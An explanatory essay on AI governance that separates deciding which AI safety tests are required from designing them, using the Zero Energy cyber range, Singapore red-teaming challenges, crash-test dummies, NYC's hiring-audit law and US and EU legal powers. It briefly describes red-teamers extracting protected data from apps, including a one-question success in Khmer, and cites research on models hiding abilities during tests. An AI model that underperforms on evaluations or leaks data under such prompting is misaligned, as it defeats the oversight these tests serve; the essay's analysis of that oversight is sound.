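# AI governance: who decides which safety tests AI systems must pass, and how that differs from designing the tests

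## Safety tests, and the rules that require them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually test them before release, and some governments test them too. These tests, called evaluations, are structured checks of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Laws require some tests, customers insist on others, and companies choose to run many themselves. Deciding which systems must pass which tests is part of AI governance, the institutions, rules and procedures through which people make and enforce decisions about AI. Other people do most of the technical work of building tests that measure the right thing.

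The AI systems being tested can vary widely. Some do one job, such as ranking job applicants from the CVs an employer uploads or marking possible tumours on medical scans. Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a current example). They can write code, draft letters, answer medical questions and also rank job applicants. With so many uses, it is hard to foresee every risk, as the UK government's AI Security Institute noted in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

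### From a model to a product

Testers have to distinguish the model from the system. Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the product people use, and it contains one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by over 100 independent experts, uses OpenAI's products as its example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other software. The European Commission treats even a bare interface as a system component.

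The meaning of a test result depends on the software around the model. A filter may block a dangerous question before it reaches the model, so a product can be fairly safe even if the model inside it is worrying. But a model that looked harmless in a chat window may turn out to be capable of much more when developers add scaffolding, which is software that lets it browse, run programs and work through a plan.

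Developers build AI systems in overlapping stages. They first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by training it further on radiology images, or by rewarding outputs that people rate well and penalising the rest. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, then assemble the system and release it. Some safety work happens well before there is anything to test, when developers choose the pre-training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that this choice greatly affects what a system can do and tends to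 do.

A company may use an AI system internally before releasing it to customers, and it keeps changing the system after release. The AI Security Institute listed several events that could justify a new test, including the addition of a tool such as web search, extra training for a specialized field, and an outsider's discovery of a way around the safeguards.

The company that builds an AI system is often not the organisation that uses it, which affects what each can test. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions used in the EU's AI Act. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The firm that sells the scan-reading software is therefore the provider, and the hospital is the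 deployer. A shop that puts its brand on someone else's software can also be a provider. The firm knows how it trained the software, while the hospital knows its own patients and scanners, which may not resemble those in the firm's data.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest kind is an accuracy test on labelled cases. Testers collect examples whose right answers they already know, keep them out of the training data, run the system on them and count how many it gets right. For language models, these tests take the form of exams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading models at over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law, but warned that some models had trained on the exam questions, which makes their scores unreliable. Even with clean data, overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose a tester has 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a tumour,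 and the software flags 90 of those 100 and also 45 of the 900 healthy ones. It is right on 945 scans, or 94.5%. But a program that never flagged anything would be right on 900, or 90%, and would miss every tumour. Testers therefore report the two rates separately, here 90% of tumours found and 95% of healthy scans cleared. The hiring tool is harder to test, because nobody knows which applicants would have done well. Past hiring decisions are an obvious stand-in, but a tool that reproduces them also reproduces whatever prejudice went into them.

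A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published one about hacking. Its staff had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage; the median was 15.4 hours and $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on every attempt. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in, and that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Disabling them is sensible when measuring what a model can do, but it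 means the result shows little about the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is strong evidence that the model can break into an unwatched network, but much weaker evidence that a member of the public could use the product to break into a real company.

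Red-teaming is the attempt to make a system misbehave, and the name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The attackers needn't be hackers. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine countries, to probe four language models for cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports 1,335 successful attempts in half a day, 86.1% of them with a single prompt, although participants were told to write like ordinary, well-meaning users. Flattering questions worked particularly well, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Before the test, experts from each country had to agree on what counted as a harmful stereotype there, and the people who marked the answers needed a written guide for borderline cases. IMDA's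 *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second round, which tested simulated apps for leaks of protected data. The same prompt could fail on one try and succeed on another, which makes it hard to give a clear pass or fail. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the data out of an app in English, whereas one simple question was enough in Khmer.

### What can stand behind a test

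Whether a company must run any of these tests depends on the legal force of the document that calls for them. The most binding is a statute, a law passed by a legislature. It can impose a duty on everyone who fits a description and enforce it with fines or a ban on sales. Legislators seldom write test procedures themselves. More often, the statute gives a public agency the power to make rules, which have the force of law as long as they stay within that power. An agency can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can change a statute, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's power.

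Committees of engineers and company representatives write most technical standards, and nobody is obliged to follow one until a statute or rule cites it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has cited such documents for crash-test dummies. Its rule *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; Hybrid III 10-Year-Old Child Test Dummy, Incorporation by Reference* makes outside technical documents part of federal regulation by citing them.

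An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, but it reaches private companies only where some statute already gives the government power over them, and the next president can withdraw it with a signature. A contract or procurement condition binds only those who sign. A hospital can refuse to buy scan-reading software that comes without test results, and a government department can do the same on a far larger scale, but a developer that doesn't want to test can walk away from the sale. (A lawyer might well put contracts higher on the list, since a court will hold a company to a contract it has signed. They stand this low because of their reach: one contract covers one deal.)

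A voluntary commitment comes last. The company publicly promises to test, and the main penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment. A lot of AI testing has relied on such promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that efforts to manage AI risks were still largely voluntary, although a small number of regulatory regimes had begun to make some practices legally required. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the dangers of more capable models. Official advice is somewhere between a promise and a rule. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of European Commission guidelines from February 2025 to July 2026, including one draft, as well as voluntary codes of practice.

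People have argued for years over whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are enough. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for opinions, OpenAI said that such commitments should suffice, at least on matters such as testing before release. The trade union federation AFL-CIO thought them insufficient, and others pointed out that few companies would pay for an outside audit unless a law or a client demanded one. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) favoured legal requirements for independent evaluation "where warranted", but left open which cases warrant it.

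### The crash test

Car safety is an older field, where designing a test is easier to distinguish from requiring one. When a car hits a barrier in a test, the dummy in the driver's seat records forces and accelerations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) describes the dummies as "measuring tools". Engineers design the dummy and have to show that it responds to a blow roughly as a human body would, gives the same reading when a laboratory repeats the same impact, and survives enough impacts to be useful. They also design the impact, including whether the car should strike a rigid barrier or ride on a sled that imitates a collision.

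However good a crash-test dummy is, a public authority still has to decide which vehicles must pass the test. The American rule on protecting people in crashes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR § 571.208*, covers passenger cars, multipurpose vehicles, buses, and trucks designed to carry at least one person. The authority also decides what counts as passing. Suppose engineers find that a certain blow to the chest would seriously injure one driver in twenty. Their measurements can't determine whether that risk is tolerable, or how much more people should pay for a car to reduce it to one in fifty. The authority sets the starting date, too. In November 2026, NHTSA moved to give carmakers two more years to comply with a requirement for automatic emergency braking, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

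Deciding which tests are required and designing those tests depend on each other. In 2000 NHTSA wanted air bags to do less harm to small women and young children, so it added new requirements and injury limits together with "an assortment of new dummies", as described in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*. It could hardly have tested protection for a small woman with only a dummy the size of an average man. Outdated dummies also limit what the tests can measure. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the dummy that dates from 1986 and was designed to represent a mid-sized American man is now closer in size to a mid-sized American woman, and there is no approved dummy for heavier people. A carmaker can therefore comply fully with the rule without measuring how a heavy driver would fare. The same organisation sometimes does both jobs. NHTSA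 writes the rules and also develops dummies, and it reports to Congress on that development work in *Test Dummies* (2023).

Of the three AI systems, the scan-reading software is most like the car, because it has one purpose and doctors can usually establish whether the tumour was there. With the hiring tool, people disagree about what counts as harm. With the frontier model, the test may not stay useful for long. American regulators first wrote a crash-test dummy into the rules in the 1970s, and a design from 1986 is still in use. By contrast, the Zero Energy test range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it the first time the institute tested the model. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes.

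## What AI governance covers and where test design begins

AI governance includes deciding which safety tests AI systems must pass. Designing those tests is a different job, just as deciding which cars must be crash-tested is different from building the dummies. But AI governance covers much more than the work of officials, and some researchers define it broadly enough to include part of test design.

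### What researchers mean by AI governance

Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, wrote an early research agenda for the field, *AI Governance* (2018). He described the field's central problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that would make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible. He focused on extreme risks, such as a war between great powers or a dictatorship that AI surveillance makes very hard to overthrow, rather than everyday applications such as hiring software. He distinguished AI safety, which studies the technical questions of how to build AI, from AI governance, which studies the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Evaluations involve both, because building one takes technical work and the result often goes to an institution that must make a decision.

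A year later, Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, gave the term two meanings. Descriptively, governance is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, where "good" usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Dafoe (2022) kept the same split. The two meanings are easy to confuse. A city that passes a badly drafted law on hiring software has engaged in AI governance in the descriptive sense, even if the law does little good. The descriptive meaning is more useful for working out who decides what, because it doesn't require first judging whether they decided well.

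Researchers disagree about what kind of thing AI governance is. Maas's survey of the field's vocabulary, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, lists five definitions. Some describe an area of study, others describe the institutions being studied, and one describes the work of changing people's incentives. Another includes norms for AI systems to follow. The broadest covers politics, laws and institutions at every level, "not just governments". The survey has a separate entry for the internal policies and structures that the most ambitious AI companies use to reduce risk.

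*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Including enforcement is useful because a testing requirement that nobody enforces is close to a voluntary commitment. The paper also names a branch of the field, technical AI governance, which covers technical analysis and tools that support governance. Such work can show where governments need to step in, for instance by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can also give decision-makers better models of the risks, which help them compare policies. Finally, it can make rules easier to enforce. For example, outside auditors can do more if testers can get reliable results without access to a model's inner workings.

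Reuel and colleagues exclude technical work that directly makes AI systems safer from technical AI governance, except where it supports governance. Which field the work belongs to therefore depends on its purpose. An engineer who runs a test to find and fix weaknesses is doing safety work. If a regulator uses the same test to check whether a company has obeyed the law, that use is technical AI governance, which Reuel and colleagues count as part of AI governance. We therefore can't use the names of the fields to separate requiring a test from designing one.

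One thing governance needs from technical people is operationalization, which means turning ethical principles, legal requirements and policy goals into concrete technical procedures or standards. This is roughly where test design begins. A legislature can forbid unfair hiring software, but somebody then has to work out what to measure to tell whether the software is unfair.

### Laws, offices and everything else

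"Legal frameworks and bureaucracy" is a short description of AI governance that works fairly well for testing requirements. A legal duty to test needs a statute or rule, and an office where people write definitions, hold hearings, answer companies' questions and take complaints. The word "bureaucracy" is also a reminder that junior officials drafting a rule can change whom a law affects, a point that gets little attention in the academic definitions.

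AI governance includes company boards and voluntary commitments as well as government rules. In one scenario in Dafoe's agenda, a leading AI laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory's own leaders would probably be the first to decide whether to go ahead and how much testing to do, and they might do so before any official knew there was a decision to make.

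Norms, the shared expectations that nobody has written into law, also matter. If researchers come to expect a full account of methods with every serious evaluation, a company that publishes only a score will look evasive, and that may be enough to change its behaviour. International agreements matter because a statute in one country can't restrain a competitor in another, and Dafoe worried about firms and countries racing each other dangerously for short-term advantage.

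None of these looser arrangements can make an unwilling company run a test. Most international agreements bind governments, which then have to pass their own laws. A testing requirement therefore depends mainly on law and administration, although these are only one part of how people decide what to test.

### Nine decisions in one testing requirement

Enforcing a rule such as "high-risk AI must pass a safety test" requires at least nine decisions. Some need legal authority, meaning the power to impose an obligation on someone else. Others need technical knowledge, and several need both.

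| Decision | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the requirement covers | Both | Only a lawmaker can impose the duty, but companies need a definition they can check a product against |
| When the test is due | Mainly legal authority | Lawmakers set the deadline, with advice on how quickly results go out of date |
| Which hazard the test addresses | Both | Ranking harms is a political choice, and knowing which are plausible takes expertise |
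| What procedure the testers follow | Mainly technical knowledge | The procedure has to measure the hazard, and give similar results when repeated |
| What result passes | Both | Testers estimate the harm at each score, and someone has to decide how much to accept |
| Who runs the test | Both | Testers need skill, and often a legal right to see the system |
| Who judges the result | Both | The judge has to understand the measurement and have the standing to rule on it |
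| What follows from failure | Legal authority | Stopping a sale or imposing a fine takes power over the company |
| Who may revise any of these | Legal authority | Changing an obligation takes the same kind of power as creating it |

For a voluntary test, a company's board supplies the authority, since it controls the company's own products.

Only the procedure is mainly technical, but test designers also influence most of the other decisions, such as where to set the pass mark. If a system's score moves by five points when testers repeat the same test, a law that allows a release at 80 and forbids it at 79 leaves the decision partly to chance. The designers can warn lawmakers that the test is too imprecise for that rule.

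The wording of a law in turn limits test designers. Maas notes that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as researchers do. A test designed for the researchers' category may then apply to a different set of products.

Lawmakers can also leave a decision out, in which case someone else usually makes it, perhaps an official, an auditor, or the company whose product is being tested. New York City's law on hiring software is a good example, because the city made some of the nine decisions in great detail and left others almost entirely open.

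### Hiring software in New York City

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November 2021. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The law is only a few pages long, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection filled in the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), published after two drafts and two public hearings. The law had taken effect on 1 January 2023, but the department did not begin enforcing it until 5 July.

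The council wrote a broad definition of the tools the law covers. It includes any tool derived from AI, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for jobs or promotions. The department then narrowed the definition by specifying what counts as substantial. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. The same software can therefore be covered at one firm but not at another. For example, an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% needs no audit unless the score can overrule the interview. If the weights are reversed, the employer needs one.

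An employer may use the tool only if the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results first. The law does not require the company that sold the software to get it audited. The audit covers the hazard of disparate impact, which means that a tool selects some groups at lower rates than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The council required auditors to look at the sex, race and ethnicity categories that employers already use in reports to the federal government, but not at age or disability.

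The department set the formula. An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 60 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 60% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67, and the men's is 1.00.

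The auditor has to repeat the calculation for combinations of sex and race because checking each separately can miss disparities. For example, a tool might select 10 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 10 white women from groups of 50 applicants each. Men and women would each have a selection rate of 40%, as would Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and race would all be 1.00. But Black men and white women would each have a selection rate of 20%, compared with 60% for the other two groups, a ratio of 0.33.

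When a tool scores people without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, or middle, score of the whole sample. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, warned in a comment on NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that scores clustered around two values could make this measure misleading. Suppose a tool gives 90 points to half the men, 51 to half the women and 40 to everybody else. With equal numbers of men and women, half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But an employer who interviews only people with at least 80 points would interview no women.

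Another commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* raised the more basic objection that fairness can't be reduced to an impact ratio and that an audit must also check whether the scores are valid. The objection is strong because a ratio of 0.67 shows that outcomes differ, but not whether the tool measures something relevant to the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to get ratios near 1.00 with a large enough sample, but it would be useless for hiring. The formula is a legal minimum, so an auditor can add a validity check, but an employer who wants the cheapest lawful audit has no reason to ask for one.

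The department also left some technical choices to the auditor. The audit must normally use records of how the tool has treated real applicants, but if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the department set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data. An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary gives the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate. In one of the department's worked examples, this exception would cover Native Americans, who make up 41 of the 2,584 applicants (1.6%).

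The rule sets no **pass mark**. The department illustrated it with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, and nothing in the rule makes that a failure. The department notes that its calculations are consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, but the city did not adopt the threshold in those guidelines. The guidelines, as federal agencies wrote them in 1978, generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so the 0.67 in the example above would have fallen short.

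The law requires an independent auditor. The rule excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit or has a significant financial interest in either. But the department keeps no list of approved auditors. During the consultation, one member of the public pointed out that auditors are businesses that may want to please large clients, and that other industries regulate their auditors.

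No one is assigned to judge the audit's result. The auditor calculates the ratios and the employer posts them online. The department checks whether the audit and the required notices exist, and passes any claim of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A low ratio could still cause an employer trouble before the Commission or in court. State law has also changed. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer may have to show that a practice with a discriminatory effect is a business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would do.

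**Consequences and revision.** Under Local Law 144, a bad audit result has no consequence, and the department's published answers confirm that employers needn't take any specific action. Employers that skip the audit face a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, with every day of use counted separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could, in theory, owe between $14,500 and $44,000. A state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The council can amend the law, and the department can change the definitions and the formula within the limits of the law.

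The city decided how to measure bias and what kind of person should measure it, but not how much bias is too much. Publishing the figures lets applicants, journalists and lawyers draw their own conclusions, and a fixed passing ratio might have encouraged employers to aim just above it. Still, an applicant who reads about a ratio of 0.33 learns that something may be wrong with the tool, but the employer is still allowed to use it.

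The council is now considering much broader rules, as Gioino (2026) reported in September in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. One of the bills, Introduction 2602, would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system, according to Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. Tomkowitz, testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants lighter obligations, complained that several of the bills would make companies comply with standards that don't exist yet. His point about order is fair, since a company can't prepare for a test or work out its cost before someone has designed it. But the procedure normally comes after the statute, and Local Law 144 had no formula for more than a year.

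### Who should design the tests

In New York, city officials were able to choose the formula themselves because the arithmetic is simple and federal guidelines already existed. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to write, and it's less clear who should write it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues tried to answer that question in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo that grew out of a workshop.

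One framework divides the work into developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting the result. It builds on a 2024 comparison of nine auditing regimes by Stein and colleagues, which concentrated on who conducts evaluations and who judges them. This division is simpler than a list of nine decisions, and it suits people planning a research programme. Development can include choosing the hazard and writing the assessment criteria as well as the procedure. But the three steps don't settle the decisions that turn an evaluation into a requirement: which systems need a test, when it is due, what happens after a failure, and who can change the rules.

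Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to get an evaluation built:

- A government AI safety institute can do the work itself. It is independent and can use classified information, but this takes a lot of public resources and does little to help other test developers get started.
- The institute can hire outside experts to work with it. That brings in specialist knowledge, at the price of more coordination.
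- Governments, foundations or AI companies can give grants to outside groups, which are freer to experiment but harder to supervise.
- AI companies can build the tests. They have the expertise and the models, and a financial interest in a flattering result.

Outside groups may have a milder form of the same conflict of interest, if they depend on repeat business from the companies they evaluate.

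The memo sets out eight criteria for choosing among these options (nine, according to its abstract). Four concern the risk: how much specialist knowledge the subject requires, how secret the information is, how urgent the test is, and whether the developer has good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access developers need to the model, how much the method costs, how much technical skill it requires, and how easily an outsider could verify that the test works. Decision-makers first identify who can build the test, then look among them for someone quick and independent enough. If a capable developer has a conflict of interest, decision-makers ask whether, and how quickly, a public body would notice a defective test.

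Who should develop a test can vary even within one subject. For a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, the memo recommends that government bodies develop it in-house, because developers could need classified information and extensive access to the model. For a test of whether a model helps people with information that is already public, it recommends funding several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop some tests that others can verify. The researchers would measure how much the model helps people with a relevant task, which requires biological expertise but not classified information.

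The memo relies on reasoning and offers no evidence that tests allocated in this way turn out better. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that several criteria depend on questions that researchers haven't studied enough, such as how large particular risks are. Before the sorting can begin, somebody also has to make political judgements about how urgent a test is and how much priority to give to preventing a particular harm, and technical workers have no special authority to make them.

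They also admit that their three steps overlap. People who interpret a result may need to know a lot about how the developers built the test. Some tests also require elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, for instance by trying different prompts or giving it extra tools. Testers often have to adjust these methods for each new model, so they are still developing the test while they run it, and they need about as much access to develop it as to run it. A law that assigned design and testing to different organisations, and forbade them to share access, could make such an evaluation worse.

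### Three awkward cases

The UK's AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy hacking test, ran it and published the results. The institute is part of the government, but its staff were doing test design when they chose the hazard and the procedure. Nobody has to take a test of this kind, and it has no legal pass mark or penalty. It becomes part of a testing requirement only if someone with authority makes it one, though it can influence companies before then. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments publish guidelines on which evaluations they expect, and say openly that these may become mandatory, so that outside groups invest in the right tests. They also warn that overconfident, very specific signals could discourage people from trying anything else.

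A different problem arises when lawmakers borrow a number from researchers. Two of the definitions that Maas collected identify frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. One sets the threshold at some large amount, "for example, 10^26", and the other at 2 × 10^24, which is 50 times lower. A model trained with 10^25 operations is a frontier model only under the second definition. This does little harm among researchers, because anyone can propose a better figure at any time. But once a statute fixes the threshold at one of these numbers, a company whose model falls just below it has no duty to test, even if that model turns out to be more dangerous than one just above.

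Maas calls the general problem governance misspecification. A law relies on a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about, and over time the stand-in stops matching it. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The engineers who supplied such a figure could have been right when they supplied it. But copying it into law changes who can correct it, so lawmakers who adopt a provisional number also need to give someone the power to replace it quickly.

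The last case is a company's frontier safety framework, in which the company names a danger, chooses a test for it and states what it will do at each result, which may include holding back a release. This is AI governance, even though it is neither a law nor the work of a government office, because the company is making the same decisions as a legislature and a regulator. The company also has the conflict of interest that Thurnherr and colleagues describe. They cite research in which people prompted or trained models to hide particular abilities during a test.

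The two jobs remain distinct inside the company. An engineer can establish that a model has reached the threshold, but the chief executive or the board decides whether to give up the revenue from releasing it. If the same executives can revise the framework to raise the threshold after seeing the score, the company hasn't really bound itself to anything. The commitment is firmer if the company fixes the threshold before testing starts and gives someone outside management a say over any change.

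## Which bodies have the power to require a test

Only a statute, or a rule that an agency makes under one, can force an unwilling company to run a test. Who can require a test therefore depends on which laws legislatures have passed and how broadly courts let agencies interpret them.

American law treats scan-reading software, hiring tools and frontier models very differently. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over medical devices in 1976. When Congress exempted some medical software in 2016, it left programs that analyse medical images under the FDA's control, so the agency can demand evidence about scan-reading software before it is sold. New York's city council passed a law requiring employers in the city to have their hiring tools audited. No federal agency has power over frontier models comparable to the FDA's over medical devices, and much of the argument in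 Washington is about whether one should.

### Old statutes and new duties

The crash-test rules have a solid legal basis in a 1966 statute, which requires the federal government to set vehicle safety standards that are practicable and objective and that meet the need for safety. Members of Congress didn't need to know anything about crash-test dummies, because they had clearly delegated the technical decisions.

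An agency that wanted to require tests of frontier models would have to find the power in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. This would have been easier under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. If a statute did not clearly settle a question, judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

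The dispute in *Loper Bright* resembles one that could easily arise over AI audits. A federal statute let the fisheries agency put observers on fishing boats. It required certain fleets to pay for their observers but didn't specify who should pay on Atlantic herring boats. The agency concluded that it could charge the herring boat owners, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and lower courts relied on *Chevron* to uphold the rule. The Supreme Court told those courts to reconsider and to decide for themselves what the statute meant.

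The Federal Trade Commission's main statute has banned unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. Suppose the commission announced that releasing an untested frontier model is an "unfair" practice. Under *Chevron*, it could have argued that its reading of the statute was at least reasonable, but now it has to persuade judges that its reading is the best one. They may give weight to the commission's experience, but they don't have to. A separate line of cases, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), also makes courts suspicious when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance based on vague old wording. The commission might still win, but developers could easily release several generations of models before the lawsuit ended.

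After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" testing standards. A court then checks that the agency stayed within the grant and explained its reasoning. Courts also still defer to agencies on findings of fact. An agency's choice of test procedure is therefore much easier to defend in court than its claim that it has the power to require a test at all. If Congress wants a testing requirement to survive in court, it needs to write the duty into the statute, but it can leave most of the test design to specialists.

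The EU has a more formal system. Under its treaties, a law can empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt delegated acts, which supplement the law or amend its non-essential parts. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. The essential choices stay with the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments, which pass EU laws.

The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk but lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. The Commission can adopt a delegated act that requires assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state. It first has to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. It can also add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems, but only within the areas already listed,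 such as employment and education. Adding a new area would take a new law.

Either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act that the Commission adopts under the AI Act. They have three months to do so, or six if either asks for more time. The EU's Court of Justice can also annul an act that exceeds the Commission's power. The US Congress has less control over its agencies' rules. Both houses must pass a resolution to overturn a rule, and the president, whose own officials probably wrote the rule, can veto the resolution.

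### The federal orders of 2023 and 2026

An executive order needs a statute behind it to bind companies, so President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The order required developers of very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and how the models had done in red-team tests. It set no pass mark for those tests, so a company could still release a model that had done terribly, as long as it reported the results.

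In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. No court had ruled on whether a 1950 statute about defence supplies could support a permanent reporting system for AI developers. If somebody had sued, the government could not have counted on the courts to give much deference to its reading of the statute after *Loper Bright*.

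For more than a year the new administration mostly opposed AI regulation. In its early 2026 policy framework, it told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" (IAPP, *A View from DC*). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump signed a new order on 2 June.

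The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

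Biden's order determined which models it covered mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Trump's goes by what a model can do, which is closer to what the government cares about. But it covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically to pass it. It also stops outside researchers from checking whether the test measures anything useful, although the agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

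Designation doesn't require the company to do anything. The order tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days. That period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose, and a public release may come later. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry wanted 14.

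The same part of the order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An official therefore can't use the NSA's designation as a reason to forbid a release. Congress could still require a licence, and agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws.

Law firms that advise AI companies nevertheless told clients to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form" but says it builds a lot of institutional machinery. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. That seems right, because if Congress later requires a cyber test, the government will already have a benchmark, people who know how to run it, and some experience of how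 long a review takes. Until then, a developer can refuse to take part without breaking the law.

### California, New York and Illinois

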